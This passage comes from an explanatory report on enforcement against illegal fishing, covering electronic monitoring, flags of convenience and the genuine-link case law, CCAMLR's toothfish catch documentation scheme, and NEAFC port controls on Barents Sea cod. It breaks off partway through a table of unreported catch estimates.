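Electronic monitoring combines cameras with satellite positions and sensors on the fishing gear. Crews can't bribe a camera, and throwing one overboard leaves a gap in the recording, but they can switch it off or block its view. In trials, reviewers' estimates from video of catch volume, fishing effort and species mix were close to observers' figures. The equipment is also getting cheaper, with installation costs in British fisheries falling by 22 percent a year from 2015 to 2017.

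Cameras work less well on purse seiners and trawlers, which bring large volumes of fish aboard at once, and cameras cannot reliably record an animal's sex or maturity. A camera on deck would probably also miss some dolphins trapped under a fold of net in the water. Cameras suit longliners better, because crews haul in fish one at a time and few longliners carry observers. Someone still has to watch the video, but none of the RFMOs that Ewell and colleagues studied had a system for reviewing footage or a penalty for interfering with the cameras.

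*Roadmap for Electronic Monitoring in RFMOs* reports at least 100 trials of electronic monitoring over two decades but only 12 fully implemented programmes. IATTC made no progress on expanding longline observer coverage at its 2025 meeting (World Fishing, *Mixed outcomes at IATTC 2025*, 2025). In October 2025, the dolphin treaty's parties discussed electronic systems to help observers record data, and agreed that a proposal to change the observer programme was premature until the secretariat had assessed what it needed (IATTC, *Meeting AIDCP 52 report*). ISSF, a seafood sustainability foundation that tuna companies helped to set up, lists electronic monitoring among the areas where the commission advanced in 2026 (*IATTC Makes Some Progress But Defers Key Tuna Management Decisions*).

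## Flags of convenience: who answers for a fishing vessel

Observers and cameras monitor only vessels whose governments require them. An owner who wants to avoid them, or who has no quota, can register the vessel in a country outside the agreement. Once the flag changes, the quota no longer applies, though the same crew may keep fishing in the same place for the same owner.

A flag of convenience is a registration in a state that has little connection to the owner and little will or means to control the vessel. Governments have never agreed on a definition or a list for fishing vessels, according to the campaign group EJF (2021). Some registers take any foreign vessel for a fee. Others look stricter, but their states' company laws are so lax that foreigners may control much of the fleet.

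### A fleet from Kaohsiung

C4ADS (2026), a research group in Washington, traced one Taiwanese fleet through several flags and companies. In 2005, eight vessels linked to Gilontas Ocean, a company in Kaohsiung, flew the flag of Georgia. The Inter-American Tropical Tuna Commission (IATTC) blacklisted them for fishing without authorization and not reporting their catch. It removed them from the list in 2007, for reasons that remain unclear. Removal usually means that a vessel has a new owner, but according to shipping data, the same Panamanian company owned and operated these vessels before, during and after the listing.

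By February 2026, at least 19 Belize-flagged fishing vessels traced back to Gilontas. Their registered owner was a company in Vanuatu with a parent company in Panama. The vessels worked out of Suriname and fished for tuna in the Atlantic. Of Belize, Vanuatu, Panama and Taiwan, only Taiwan lets the public see who holds a company's shares.

Gilontas companies also owned the carrier ship where the observer Keith Davis was working when he disappeared in 2015 and the longliner that was passing fish to it at the time. Investigators never solved the case.

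C4ADS gives no evidence that the 19 vessels are fishing illegally now, and companies also use such structures to save tax. Belize belongs to ICCAT, so the vessels are still bound by its rules. But if one of them broke those rules, the responsibility for punishing it would fall to Belize, whose small government has little power over the people who profit.

### Who gains from a cheap flag?

In the worked example, six countries run 140 vessels, and each vessel earns $350,000 a year. If one more vessel joins the fishery under an outside flag, it earns $347,500, and the other 140 lose $2,500 each, or $350,000 in total. A registry that charges $10,000 a year for its flag bears none of this loss, because it has no fleet in the fishery.

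Other owners will follow until the profit from fishing no longer covers the fee:

| Vessels under outside flags | Profit per vessel before the fee | Members' total profit | Registry's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $350,000 | $49 million | None |
| 60 | $200,000 | $28 million | $0.6 million |
| 136 | $10,000 | $1.4 million | $1.36 million |

In the last row, the members lose $47.6 million a year and the registry gains $1.36 million. The members could easily afford to pay the registry to turn fishing vessels away, but another country could then offer its flag, and even landlocked states are allowed to do so. The Pacific islands kept the price of a fishing day high because nobody else could sell access to their waters, whereas a registry's customers can go to another registry.

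### What the law asks of a flag state

Article 91 of the Law of the Sea Convention lets each state decide which ships may fly its flag. It requires a "genuine link" between the state and the ship but does not define the term. Under Article 92, a ship on the high seas is subject only to its flag state, with few exceptions, and may not change flags during a voyage unless its ownership or registration really changes. Article 94 requires the flag state to control its ships, keep a register of them and make sure their officers are qualified. Another state that has clear grounds to think the flag state is not meeting these duties may report this to the flag state, which must then investigate.

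Articles 116 to 119 cover fishing on the high seas. Article 116 sets out the qualified freedom to fish there. Article 117 obliges every state to take conservation measures for its own nationals, and Article 118 obliges states to cooperate, where appropriate by setting up RFMOs. Article 119 requires them to base catch limits on the best scientific evidence and to share their data. Because Article 117 refers to nationals, not ships, the owner's country also has a duty, whatever flag the vessel flies.

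### The genuine link in court

The main test of the genuine link concerned the *Saiga*, a tanker that sold fuel to fishing boats off West Africa. A Cypriot company owned it, a Scottish firm managed it and the crew was Ukrainian. The ship had previously been registered in Malta, and in March 1997 it joined the register of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines in the Caribbean. Its provisional certificate expired in September, Guinea seized the ship in October, and Saint Vincent issued a permanent certificate a month later.

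Saint Vincent brought a case before the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which the Convention created. Guinea argued that it did not have to recognize the ship's flag because the ship had no genuine link with Saint Vincent. The judges rejected this argument in *M/V "SAIGA" (No. 2)* (1999). In 1956 the UN's International Law Commission had proposed that states should have to recognize a ship's nationality only if it had a genuine link with its flag state, but governments left that condition out of the 1958 treaty on which Article 91 is based. Article 94 also does not allow a state that discovers lax control to disregard the flag. The judges concluded that the genuine-link requirement is meant to make flag states carry out their duties, not to let other states challenge a registration. They also found that Guinea had not proved that a link was missing.

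This reading makes sense because if coastal governments could decide for themselves that a ship's link was too weak, they could seize foreign ships whenever they wanted. But under the ruling, other states can do little about a weak link except complain to the government that accepted it.

Guinea-Bissau made the same argument about the *Virginia G*, another tanker that refuelled fishing boats. It had seized the tanker in 2009 and held it for 14 months. The tanker flew Panama's flag and belonged to a company registered there. Guinea-Bissau called this a flag of convenience because neither the owner nor the crew came from Panama. Panama pointed to its annual safety inspections and the technical certificates it had required. García-Gallardo and Mizzi, two lawyers who summarized the case, report that the tribunal found a genuine link between the ship and Panama and rejected Guinea-Bissau's objections.

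Guinea-Bissau itself had taken the tanker's real owner into account. Its order releasing the ship cites friendly relations with Spain and notes that the ship belonged to a Spanish company. *Navire « Virginia G »*, the French text of the ITLOS judgment, reproduces the order.

### Treaties that left registration alone

Governments had already tried to define the link in a 1986 UN convention, which would have required states to ensure some national participation in either the ownership or the crewing of their ships. It never came into force because too few states ratified it. It would not have helped with fishing vessels, since it covered only ships carrying goods or passengers.

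FAO's members then set out to write a treaty against reflagging. They could not agree on who may register a vessel, so they regulated permission to fish instead. Under the 1993 Compliance Agreement, in force since 2003, a vessel needs its flag state's authorization to fish on the high seas, and the state may authorize only vessels it can control. If another party has withdrawn a vessel's authorization for undermining conservation rules, the new flag state must normally wait three years before authorizing it. The state can make an exception if a new owner shows that the old one has no remaining interest in the vessel, but secret company records make this hard to check.

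The 1995 Fish Stocks Agreement has a similar authorization rule. It also requires flag states to investigate alleged violations promptly and impose penalties that take away the profit from illegal fishing. Neither treaty sets conditions for registering a vessel or binds a state that hasn't joined it.

Ratification may not change much either. *Flags for sale* tested 38 possible reasons for a flag's popularity with foreign owners. It found that the most desirable flags belong largely to countries that do not cooperate in managing shared fish stocks, whether or not those countries have ratified the main agreements.

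### The 2015 advisory opinion

The Sub-Regional Fisheries Commission has seven member countries in West Africa, all with a serious illegal fishing problem (Stephens, 2015, *ITLOS Advisory Opinion*). In 2013 it asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) what obligations a flag state has when its vessels fish illegally in another country's exclusive economic zone, and whether the flag state can be held liable.

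ITLOS's *Case 21 Advisory Opinion* (2015) held that the flag state owes "due diligence". It must do its utmost to prevent illegal fishing by its vessels, but it does not have to guarantee that none occurs. It has to forbid its vessels to fish in another country's zone without permission, make sure they are properly marked, monitor them and punish offenders severely enough to remove the profit. If a coastal state reports an offence, the flag state must investigate, act where appropriate and tell the coastal state what it did.

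A flag state is liable only for failing in its own duty, not for its vessels' offences themselves. A government that never monitored its fleet could be liable after a single illegal trip, while one with many offenders could avoid liability if it had taken all the necessary and appropriate measures. The judges were unanimous about the duty and voted 18 to 2 on liability, according to ITLOS's *Tribunal Delivers Its Advisory Opinion Regarding Illegal, Unreported and Unregulated Fishing Activities* (2015). They added that where the European Union has signed the agreement giving its members' vessels access, the EU is liable rather than the individual member state.

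The opinion is not binding, and the judges limited it to the zones of the seven countries. *The ITLOS Advisory Opinion in Case No. 21* (Owen, 2016) argues that the opinion could support claims elsewhere, because it rests on the Law of the Sea Convention and on general rules of state responsibility. Applying it to the high seas would take further argument, because the judges relied partly on the duty to obey a coastal state's fishing laws, which do not apply there. However, they also cited duties that apply in all waters.

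### Why coastal states rarely sue

No coastal state appears to have won a judgment against an open registry over illegal fishing since 2015. The lack of a court is not the main obstacle because, as Owen explains, one party to the Convention can usually take another to binding arbitration without the other's consent to that particular case, unless the two have agreed on a different binding procedure.

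Proof is harder because the coastal state has to show what a foreign government failed to do, and that government holds most of the evidence, such as its inspection records and its letters to the owner. The standard is also vague. BIICL's *A Commentary on ITLOS' Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* describes the tribunal's later call for "stringent" due diligence, but nobody knows exactly how closely a small registry must monitor a fishing fleet. A registry can also appear diligent by striking a vessel off as soon as a complaint arrives, which frees the owner to find another flag.

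Governments also have financial and political reasons not to sue. An arbitration may cost more than the fish one vessel stole were worth, and if the ruling made registries more careful, neighbours who had paid nothing would benefit too. A government may also depend on aid or access fees from the country it would have to sue. In its own EEZ, it can arrest the vessel instead, which is cheaper.

The clearest finding against a flag state concerned China, which is not a flag of convenience. In 2016 an arbitral tribunal found that China had failed to exercise due diligence when Chinese boats fished in the Philippines' EEZ. Chinese government ships had escorted the boats, so the Philippines did not have to prove what officials in Beijing knew. China rejected the ruling.

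### How owners use flags

*Flag use behavior and IUU activity within the international fishing fleet* (Miller and Sumaila, 2014) compared an official list of illegal fishing vessels with the global fleet. Listed vessels were more likely to fly the flag of a state that persistently fails to meet its obligations, to fly a flag that did not match the owner's country, and to have little information available about their owners. This supports the usual suspicion about flags of convenience, but the list contains only vessels that officials identified and agreed to name. Members of regional fisheries management organizations can often block the listing of their own vessels, while non-members have no vote, so the comparison may exaggerate how much more common these flags are among illegal vessels.

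In *Tracking the elusive and shifting identities of the global fishing fleet*, Park, Van Osdel, Turner and colleagues (2023) combined a decade of satellite positions for about 35,000 fishing and support vessels with records from more than 40 public registers to reconstruct each vessel's changes of name and flag. Owners moved vessels between the flags of 116 states, but 20 states accounted for about 80 percent of the moves. Vessels that were internationally unregulated or had no public authorization did almost a fifth of the fishing on the high seas. Global Fishing Watch summarizes the results in *Research Helps Unmask Shifting Vessel Identities in the Global Fishing Fleet*.

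Most of the flag changes happened in a few ports in Asia, Latin America, Africa and the Pacific islands, sometimes ones with no connection to either flag. Support vessels, which carry fuel out and bring fish back, also change flags, as the *Saiga* did when it left Malta's register. Rules aimed only at fishing boats would not cover them. According to Dialogue Earth, illegal, unreported and unregulated (IUU) fishing is more common among vessels that keep changing names, flags or owners.

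The study's figures don't measure illegal fishing, though. A vessel without a public authorization may have a private one, and an owner who has used the same flag of convenience for twenty years isn't counted as reflagging. Satellite tracking also misses vessels that switch off their transmitters or carry none. *Casting light on the workings of illegal fishing markets* cites radar data from 2017 to 2021 suggesting that only about a quarter of fishing vessels over 15 metres were publicly visible at any moment.

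A vessel's flag may have little to do with where it works, as Panama's fleet shows. Oceana's *Whose Flag is it Anyway?* calculates that in 2024 the fleet's visible vessels spent 0.24 percent of their fishing time in Panama's own waters and made 3.1 percent of their port visits to Panamanian ports. Panamanian inspectors would seldom have had the chance to board them in either place.

Oceana's *Beyond the Flag* (2025) found no information on the legal owner, the first layer of ownership, for more than 60 percent of large fishing vessels. It classes more than one in six large fishing vessels as owned by a company outside the flag state, most often under the flags of Panama, Belize and Honduras. The true share could be quite different because so many owners are unknown.

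### New flags and false flags

Vanuatu has recently attracted Chinese squid boats. In February 2026, C4ADS counted 30 active Chinese-owned fishing and refrigerated cargo vessels under Vanuatu's flag. None had flown that flag before November 2022, and more than half had joined since October 2024. Another 22 vessels with similar names and histories have no declared parent company, so the total may be 52. The largest fleet, with at least 13 trawlers, belongs to a Vanuatu company owned by a Hong Kong company, which is owned by a company in mainland China.

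The trawlers fish for squid just outside Argentina's EEZ. Their owners may be avoiding Chinese rules, since China limits the size of its distant-water fleet and closes part of the area to its own squid boats for some of the year. They have no international quota to avoid, because no RFMO manages the squid there. Argentina has fined two of the Vanuatu-flagged trawlers since December 2024 for operating illegally inside its zone.

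Other shipowners fly false flags, with no real registration behind them. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, listed 587 such ships in November 2026, up from 529 in April, as reported in Ship & Bunker's *IMO Calls for Coordinated Action Against Fraudulent Ship Registries* (2026). Almost 40 states have complained that others were using their flags without permission. The IMO's count covers ships of every kind, and *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands* (Schuler, 2026) connects the problem to the "shadow fleet" that carries Russian oil. A false flag protects a fishing vessel less than a cheap real one does, because a ship with no nationality has no flag state to protect it, and any country's navy may board it to check its papers.

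### Can officials reach the owner?

A vessel needs an identity that survives a change of flag. An IMO number provides one because it stays with the hull for life, even if the owner renames the ship. ICCAT's IMO number requirement still leaves out some vessels between 12 and 20 metres that other tuna RFMOs cover, according to Oceana, The Pew Charitable Trusts and WWF's *Call for the ICCAT to support stronger transparency and anti-IUU measures* (2026). In the Mediterranean, campaigners complain that delays in identifying vessels are weakening enforcement (Strong (2026), *Mediterranean fisheries face transparency challenges*). But a number only identifies the ship. IATTC had identified the eight Gilontas vessels on its blacklist, and still removed them from the list while the same company owned them.

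Public ownership records would help more, if enough countries kept them. Sixteen countries adopted the Mombasa Declaration in June 2026, promising greater transparency to fight illegal fishing, as Sturgeon (2026) reports in *How Shining a Light on Ships Could Help Solve Illegal Fishing*. An owner can still avoid being traced by registering one company in a country that did not adopt it. RFMOs could get around this by refusing to authorize any vessel whose owner does not name the people who control it. Owners would then have to supply information that officials would otherwise have to search for in four countries. ICCAT's working groups have discussed ownership transparency, but its members had not adopted such a rule when their 2026 meeting began.

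Requiring owners to be citizens of the flag state does little by itself, because a foreign company can own the vessel through a local one. A more promising kind of law applies to owners wherever their vessels are registered. Since 2010 the EU has prohibited its nationals from taking part in or supporting illegal fishing under any flag, which fits the duty in Article 117.

Charging the real owner also matters because a shell company limits what officials can collect. The outside vessel in the worked example earns $347,500 a year, so if officials catch an illegal vessel one year in ten, a fine has to exceed about $3.5 million to deter its owner. If the shell company's only asset is a $1 million vessel, officials can collect at most $1 million. The expected cost is then only $100,000 a year, and illegal fishing is still profitable. Companies with illegal fishing offences own 5.74 vessels on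 average, according to *Casting light on the workings of illegal fishing markets*. If a court could seize six vessels of that value, the expected cost would be $600,000 a year.

But the owner's government must be willing to bring the case, and it has a financial reason not to. If the owner of the outside vessel lives in one of the six member countries, that country's own 23 or so vessels together lose about $58,000 a year, while the owner brings home $337,500 after paying the registry. The country gains about $280,000 by not bringing the case, and the other five bear most of the damage. RFMO members that could not reach the owners have therefore targeted the catch instead, as they did with Patagonian toothfish.

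## Patagonian toothfish: tracing the catch of illegal fleets

An owner who hides a vessel behind a foreign flag and a shell company still has to land and sell the fish. The Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR), which manages fishing in the Southern Ocean, used this to fight an illegal fleet it could rarely catch at sea.

Patagonian toothfish live in deep water off southern South America and around the islands and underwater banks farther south. Restaurants in the United States, Europe and Japan pay high prices for them and often sell them as Chilean sea bass. CCAMLR's treaty took effect in 1982 and covers about 35 million square kilometres. Much of this area is high seas, but South Africa, France and Australia control fishing around their own islands in its Indian Ocean part.

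Large numbers of illegal vessels appeared in the western Indian Ocean in 1996 and reached the French and Australian islands in 1997, according to the Australian Antarctic Division's *A history of the Patagonian toothfish fishery*. Like most licensed vessels, they fished with longlines. *Patagonian Toothfish* (Miller 2004) reports that observers sighted more than 40 of them around South Africa's Prince Edward Islands in the 1997/98 season alone. Many flew the flags of countries outside CCAMLR, and CCAMLR's members had little authority over them on the high seas.

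### Estimating a catch that nobody reports

CCAMLR's usual method starts from sightings by patrols and licensed vessels:

illegal catch = vessels × voyages a year × days fished per voyage × catch per day.

The estimate uses the daily catch per vessel in the nearest licensed fishery. If a vessel makes three voyages a year, fishes for 40 days on each and catches 5 tonnes a day, it takes 600 tonnes a year. The method misses vessels that nobody sees, and there could be many of them in such remote waters.

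For the year to June 1997, scientists also estimated the unreported catch from landings in southern African and Mauritian ports. CCAMLR's *Report of the Sixteenth Meeting of the Scientific Committee* (1997) gives an estimate of 38,000 to 42,800 tonnes based on sightings and 74,000 to 82,200 tonnes based on landings. Licensed vessels reported 10,337 tonnes from CCAMLR's waters, so the estimated illegal catch was about four to eight times as large. The scientists could not reconcile the two estimates, but suspected that the sightings had missed much of the fishing.

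Later totals also conflict. In a 1999 statement published by Scoop, a New Zealand minister said that illegal vessels had taken more than 90,000 tonnes in three years. The Australian Antarctic Division's *Illegal fishing in the Southern Ocean* puts the illegal catch at only 80,960 tonnes over six years, nearly the same as the legal catch. The two totals may cover different waters, and CCAMLR has often revised its figures. *Global Cooperation among Diverse Organizations to Reduce Illegal Fishing* (Österblom and Bodin, 2012) puts the illegal catch at around 35,000 tonnes at its peak.

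The wildlife trade group TRAFFIC instead added up the toothfish in countries' trade records, converted the total to whole fish and subtracted the reported landings. The table combines CCAMLR's 1997 figures with those in *Continuing CCAMLR's Fight against IUU Fishing for Toothfish* (Lack 2008).

| Year | CCAMLR's estimate of illegal catch (tonnes) | Estimate from landings or trade (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
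| 1996/97 | 38,000 to 42,800 | 74,000 to 82,200 |
| 1999/2000 | 8,500 | 21,500 to 33,800 |
| 2003 | 7,422 | 1,380 |
| 2004 | 2,178 | 6,259 |
| 2005 | 2,578 | 8,682 |
| 2006 | 3,420 | 4,473 |
| 2007 | 3,615 | 5,671 |

The trade figures are also uncertain. The total omits toothfish labelled as sea bass, and it may count fish twice when one country imports it and another buys it after processing. Because the method subtracts one large number from another, a small error in either can change the result considerably. If the figure for total trade in 2007 were 5 percent too high, the true illegal catch would be 30 percent lower than the table shows.

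### A document that follows the fish

CCAMLR's members agreed in 1999 that toothfish would need a catch document wherever it was landed or traded, and the scheme took effect in May 2000. Unlike ICCAT's early bluefin certificate, CCAMLR's document starts with the vessel. It also covers toothfish caught outside the commission's own waters. The current rules, in CCAMLR's *Catch Documentation Scheme for Dissostichus spp* (2022), work like this:

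1. **Catch.** The vessel reports the weight of its toothfish and where and when it caught them. This information goes into an electronic catch document.
2. **Flag state.** Officials compare the reported area with the vessel's satellite positions and check its authorization to fish. If everything fits, they add a confirmation number. They must withhold the number if they have reason to think the report is inaccurate or the catch broke CCAMLR's rules.
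3. **Landing.** An official of the port state certifies the landing. Countries in the scheme may not let anyone land toothfish without a catch document.
4. **Export.** The exporting government validates an export document, which carries the number of the original catch document and travels with the shipment. If another country later ships the fish onward, it issues a re-export document.
5. **Import.** Customs officers check that the papers account for all the fish in the shipment and match the electronic record. They can also inspect the fish.

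A shipment with no catch document cannot legally enter. A forged document should fail at customs because the electronic system has no matching record. Reusing a real document is also risky. If a company has landed 100 tonnes and already exported 80 under one catch document, a second shipment of 50 tonnes will bring its recorded exports to 130 tonnes, more than it landed.

When something looks wrong, the importing country asks the exporting country and the flag state to help explain it. If they conclude that the document is false or the catch broke the rules, nobody in the scheme may trade the fish. Governments can sell confiscated toothfish with a special document, but they are supposed to ensure that the people behind the catch don't receive the proceeds.

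Miller reports that by 2004 the scheme covered more than 90 percent of the world's toothfish trade, and undocumented fish sold for at least 20 percent less. A discount like that would not stop illegal fishing by itself. In the worked example, it would cut the outside vessel's yearly profit from $347,500 to $218,000. But it would make other penalties more effective. If officials catch the vessel one year in ten, the fine needed to deter its owner falls from about $3.5 million to $2.2 million.

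### False fishing grounds and open ports

The scheme depends heavily on the flag state's check. A crew can fish illegally in CCAMLR's waters and report that the toothfish came from the high seas farther north, where the commission's catch limits do not apply. If the flag state does not look closely at the satellite record, it issues a genuine document for the illegal catch. CCAMLR passed a resolution urging members to check such claims, especially for toothfish reported from the western Indian Ocean (FAO Area 51). Importing countries may now demand satellite evidence for fish reported from outside CCAMLR's waters.

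Illegal operators could also sell in places that did not require documents. In 2007 CCAMLR noted that Hong Kong and Indonesia were not applying the scheme and that Singapore applied only part of it. Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia were also letting in vessels that RFMOs had identified as fishing illegally. Lack wanted CCAMLR to allow trade sanctions against governments that failed to control their vessels or nationals, but warned that a targeted government might block the sanctions if it was a CCAMLR member.

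### Blacklists, patrols and prosecutions

CCAMLR keeps one blacklist of vessels flagged to its members and another of vessels flagged to other states. Members are supposed to refuse listed vessels licences, supplies and normal access to their ports. But listed vessels can keep operating if they have other ports to use. Australia told CCAMLR that its patrols saw two listed vessels in CCAMLR's area in the 2009–10 season.

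Members' toothfish vessels must also carry satellite trackers. In 2008 vessels could still report their positions to CCAMLR through the flag state, and Lack recommended sending the data to CCAMLR and the flag state at the same time. This would give the flag state less opportunity to withhold or change it. Trackers do little against illegal vessels that don't carry them, so governments still needed patrol ships.

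In August 2003 an Australian patrol found the *Viarsa*, which flew Uruguay's flag, fishing near Heard Island. The patrol chased it for 21 days and 3,900 nautical miles into the Atlantic, where South Africa and Britain helped stop it. Australia seized the ship and 85 tonnes of toothfish, but a jury later acquitted the crew.

Losing a ship could cost an owner far more than a fine. Australia caught the *South Tomi* in 2001 with more than 100 tonnes of toothfish, worth about US$500,000 at the price Miller uses. The fine was A$136,000, the largest up to then, but Australia also confiscated the ship. Australia arrested the *Volga* in 2002, and the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea set a bond of about A$2 million for its release. The owner never paid the bond, which was close to the ship's value.

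An owner whose ship is seized can buy another. South Africa acted against a whole company, Hout Bay Fishing, fining it 40 million rand for illegal dealings in toothfish and revoking its licences. In 2003 the United States charged people behind the business, some of them dual American and South African citizens, with smuggling toothfish and rock lobster. The main defendants pleaded guilty in 2004 and faced losing at least US$5 million in assets. Prosecutors could reach these people because they were citizens of, or did business in, countries willing to bring a case. Miller notes that Australia, New Zealand, Norway and Spain had also made rules for their nationals' fishing, but many authorities seemed unwilling or unable to pursue the people who profited.

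### Why licensed firms wanted enforcement

CCAMLR takes the estimated illegal catch into account when it sets catch limits. If scientists think a stock can support a catch of 3,000 tonnes and expect illegal vessels to take 1,000, licensed vessels can have only 2,000. Illegal vessels also avoided the cost of protecting seabirds and carrying observers. Licensed firms therefore had a direct financial reason to help catch them. In the Mediterranean, many of the vessels hiding bluefin belonged to the fleets that held the quotas, so the industry had much less reason to expose cheating. Licensed and illegal operators were not completely separate in the toothfish fishery either, since Hout Bay Fishing had licences of its own.

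Campaigners mostly joined because the fishing was killing birds. Albatrosses and petrels drown when they take bait from longlines, and the New Zealand minister estimated in 1999 that the illegal fleet had killed 175,000 to 250,000 seabirds. A member of a small Norwegian campaign group raised money to find out who was behind the illegal fishing. Meanwhile, environmentalists and fishing companies in Australia's delegation to CCAMLR were reaching the same conclusions about the threat.

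These contacts led to ISOFISH, a research group that collected information from licensed fishermen and campaigners. It named vessels, companies and ports, and published reports on operators linked to Norway, Chile and Mauritius. Norway and Chile were CCAMLR members, so diplomats might have found it awkward to do the same. After ISOFISH closed, COLTO, an association of licensed toothfish companies, took up the work and published its own reports on illegal fleets in 2002 and 2003. According to COLTO's *IUU History*, illegal fishing dropped while ISOFISH was active and rose again after it closed, because operators no longer feared exposure. COLTO has an interest in crediting the industry, but CCAMLR also used sightings from licensed vessels in its estimates.

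### What made the illegal catch fall?

Henrik Österblom and Carl Folke studied this cooperation through interviews, surveys, earlier research and data on who worked with whom. According to *A southern comfort*, the Stockholm Resilience Centre's summary of their 2013 paper, they found that a few individuals built informal networks. These networks led to new organizations such as ISOFISH and then helped CCAMLR strengthen its formal rules. By official estimates, illegal fishing fell to less than a tenth of its former level.

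The table broadly supports the size of that fall. CCAMLR's estimate for 2007 is about 9 percent of its 1997 estimate, and the trade figure for 2007 is 7 or 8 percent of the 1997 landings figure. The cause is harder to establish, because interviews can show how people came to work together but not how much illegal fishing there would have been without that cooperation.

The timing makes it hard to give the catch documents most of the credit for the decline. CCAMLR's estimate of the illegal catch had already fallen by about 80 percent by the 1999/2000 season, which was mostly over before the documents became compulsory. Some researchers suggest that operators cut back or tried to become legal because they expected the scheme. Under the other estimates, the documents could have had a larger effect, because the illegal catch was still 21,500 to 33,800 tonnes in 1999/2000 and was about 5,700 tonnes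 in 2007.

Illegal vessels may also have run short of fish. They moved east from one island group to the next, as they would if they were depleting each ground in turn, and they left the stock around the Prince Edward Islands in poor condition. Miller accepts that some stocks may have become too small to be worth poaching. But licensed vessels kept fishing around Kerguelen and Heard Island after most illegal ones had gone, so patrols probably explain more of the decline in illegal fishing there than a shortage does. A shortage also would not make undocumented toothfish cheaper than documented.

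Fuel costs are another possible explanation for the decline, because the voyages are very long. However, oil was unusually cheap in 1998, when the illegal catch was already falling. Higher prices after 2003 may have discouraged some trips, but they would have raised costs for licensed vessels too. The most likely explanation is that depleted fishing grounds and publicity mattered most in the early years, and patrols and documents mattered more later.

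### The last illegal vessels

Patrols also pushed some of the fishing elsewhere. From about 2005 the remaining illegal vessels moved south into international waters, where they increasingly caught Antarctic toothfish, a related species. On Banzare Bank in 2006/07, they took an estimated 2,293 tonnes, nine times the legal catch of 253 tonnes.

The illegal fleets also switched from longlines to gillnets, walls of netting that trap almost anything that swims into them. CCAMLR banned deep-sea gillnets in 2006. According to the Australian Antarctic Division's *Illegal, unreported and unregulated fishing*, they endanger sharks, rays and marine mammals. The nets also made the illegal catch harder to estimate. In 2010 scientists told CCAMLR that they had trouble accounting for how long crews left the nets in the water and how many fish died in lost nets.

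Between five and ten illegal vessels were active for much of 2005 to 2014. Late in 2014 the campaign group Sea Shepherd sent ships to find them. Its crews followed one, the *Thunder*, for more than three months until it sank off West Africa in April 2015. Interpol circulated notices about the others, and according to COLTO the authorities arrested every vessel that had not sunk. Sea Shepherd had no power to arrest anyone, but by staying close to a vessel it could make fishing difficult and tell governments where the vessel was.

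CCAMLR has made no official estimate of the illegal catch since 2011. COLTO, using market prices and surveillance, estimates that it averaged less than 250 tonnes a year from 2016 to 2022, under 1 percent of the world's toothfish catch. Nobody had seen a blacklisted vessel in CCAMLR's area for several years. The lack of sightings is good evidence that the old fleet has gone, but weaker evidence about unlisted vessels, especially where few ships are around to see them.

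## Barents Sea cod: closing ports to illegal catch

The Barents Sea, north of Norway and Russia, has the largest cod stock in the world. Each year the two countries together set the total allowable catch, leave about 15 percent of it for other countries and split the rest evenly. Most of the illegal toothfish came from vessels with no right to catch it, but the main offenders in the Barents Sea were licensed Russian trawlers that caught more cod than their quotas allowed and sold the excess in foreign ports.

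Soviet officials used to check a trawler's reports against the records of the plant that processed its fish. As Stokke explains in *External Shocks, Resilience and Barents Sea Fisher Compliance* (2022), this check failed when Russian crews began selling cod abroad after the reforms of the late 1980s, because officials at home no longer saw the delivery records. Norwegian inspectors could board Russian trawlers in Norwegian waters, but they did not know each trawler's quota, so they could only compare its logbook with the fish in its hold. Unreported catches reached an estimated 130,000 tonnes in 1992, more than a third of that year's catch limit.

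At first most of the fish that Russian crews sold abroad went to Norway, and in 1993 the two countries set up a committee to share landing records. Around the year 2000, more crews began sending their cod to British, German, Dutch and Spanish ports, often by transferring it to cargo ships at sea. The committee had no records from those ports. WWF (2008) estimated that the illegal catch for 2005 was more than 100,000 tonnes, worth €225 million.

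### Counting fish from space

Aanes, Nedreaas and Ulvatn (2011), in *Estimation of total retained catch based on frequency of fishing trips*, describe how scientists estimated the unreported catch. They counted trips from satellite records, estimated each vessel's capacity from its size, and used coastguard inspections to judge how much it usually carried. If a fleet makes 1,000 trips in vessels that can each hold 300 tonnes, and inspectors find the holds 80 percent full on average, the fleet has caught about 240,000 tonnes. If its owners report 200,000 tonnes, about 40,000 are unreported.

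The method assumes that the inspected trips are typical. If the coastguard mostly boards vessels that look heavily loaded, the estimate will be too high. Russia accepted that substantial cheating took place but thought the published figures were exaggerated. *Trade Measures and the Combat of IUU Fishing* (Stokke, 2009) cites Russian auditors who put their country's 2005 catch at about 240,000 tonnes, against a quota of 201,000. That implies an excess of about 39,000 tonnes, whereas ICES estimated 166,000.

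### No confirmation, no landing

In May 2007 NEAFC, the northeast Atlantic's RFMO, began requiring the flag state to vouch for frozen fish before a foreign vessel could land it in a member's port. NEAFC's earlier controls had covered only the high-seas stocks it regulated. The new scheme also covered fish from national waters, including Barents Sea cod.

A later version of the rules, published by NEAFC, normally requires the captain to notify the port at least three working days before arrival. A cargo ship has to list the fish from each trawler separately. The port forwards the notice to the trawler's flag state, which must confirm four things:

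- the trawler had enough quota;
- it had reported the catch;
- it had permission to fish in the area it named;
- satellite data show that it was there.

Without this confirmation, the port cannot release the fish for sale. It can let the crew unload into storage that officials control, and it can confiscate the fish if no confirmation arrives within 14 days. Members must also inspect at least 5 percent of fresh landings and 7.5 percent of frozen ones.

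Suppose a Russian trawler with a quota of 1,000 tonnes lands 400 tonnes in the Netherlands, 400 in Spain and 400 in Britain. Before 2007, officials at each port saw only a catch well within the quota. Under the scheme, all three notices go to Moscow, and the third brings the total to 1,200 tonnes. The scheme gave Russian officials back the information on landings they had lost when crews stopped landing their fish in Russia.

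The scheme works against skippers who deceive their own government. It is much less effective when the government approves of the fishing, which is why some NEAFC members adopted a separate port ban for Russian mackerel in 2026.

### Did the port scheme stop the cheating?

The table gives ICES and Norwegian estimates in tonnes. The ICES estimates and the catch limits appear in *Northeast Arctic cod (ICES subareas 1 and 2)*, the yearly advice of a joint Russian-Norwegian group of scientists (JRN-AFWG). The Norwegian estimates come from Stokke's 2009 article, BarentsObserver's *Overfishing down 84 percent* and *The Office of the Auditor General's follow-up of the parallel audit* (Norway, 2011).

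| Year | Unreported catch, ICES | Unreported catch, Norway | Total allowable catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 90,000 | About 100,000 | 395,000 |
| 2003 | 115,000 | About 100,000 | 395,000 |
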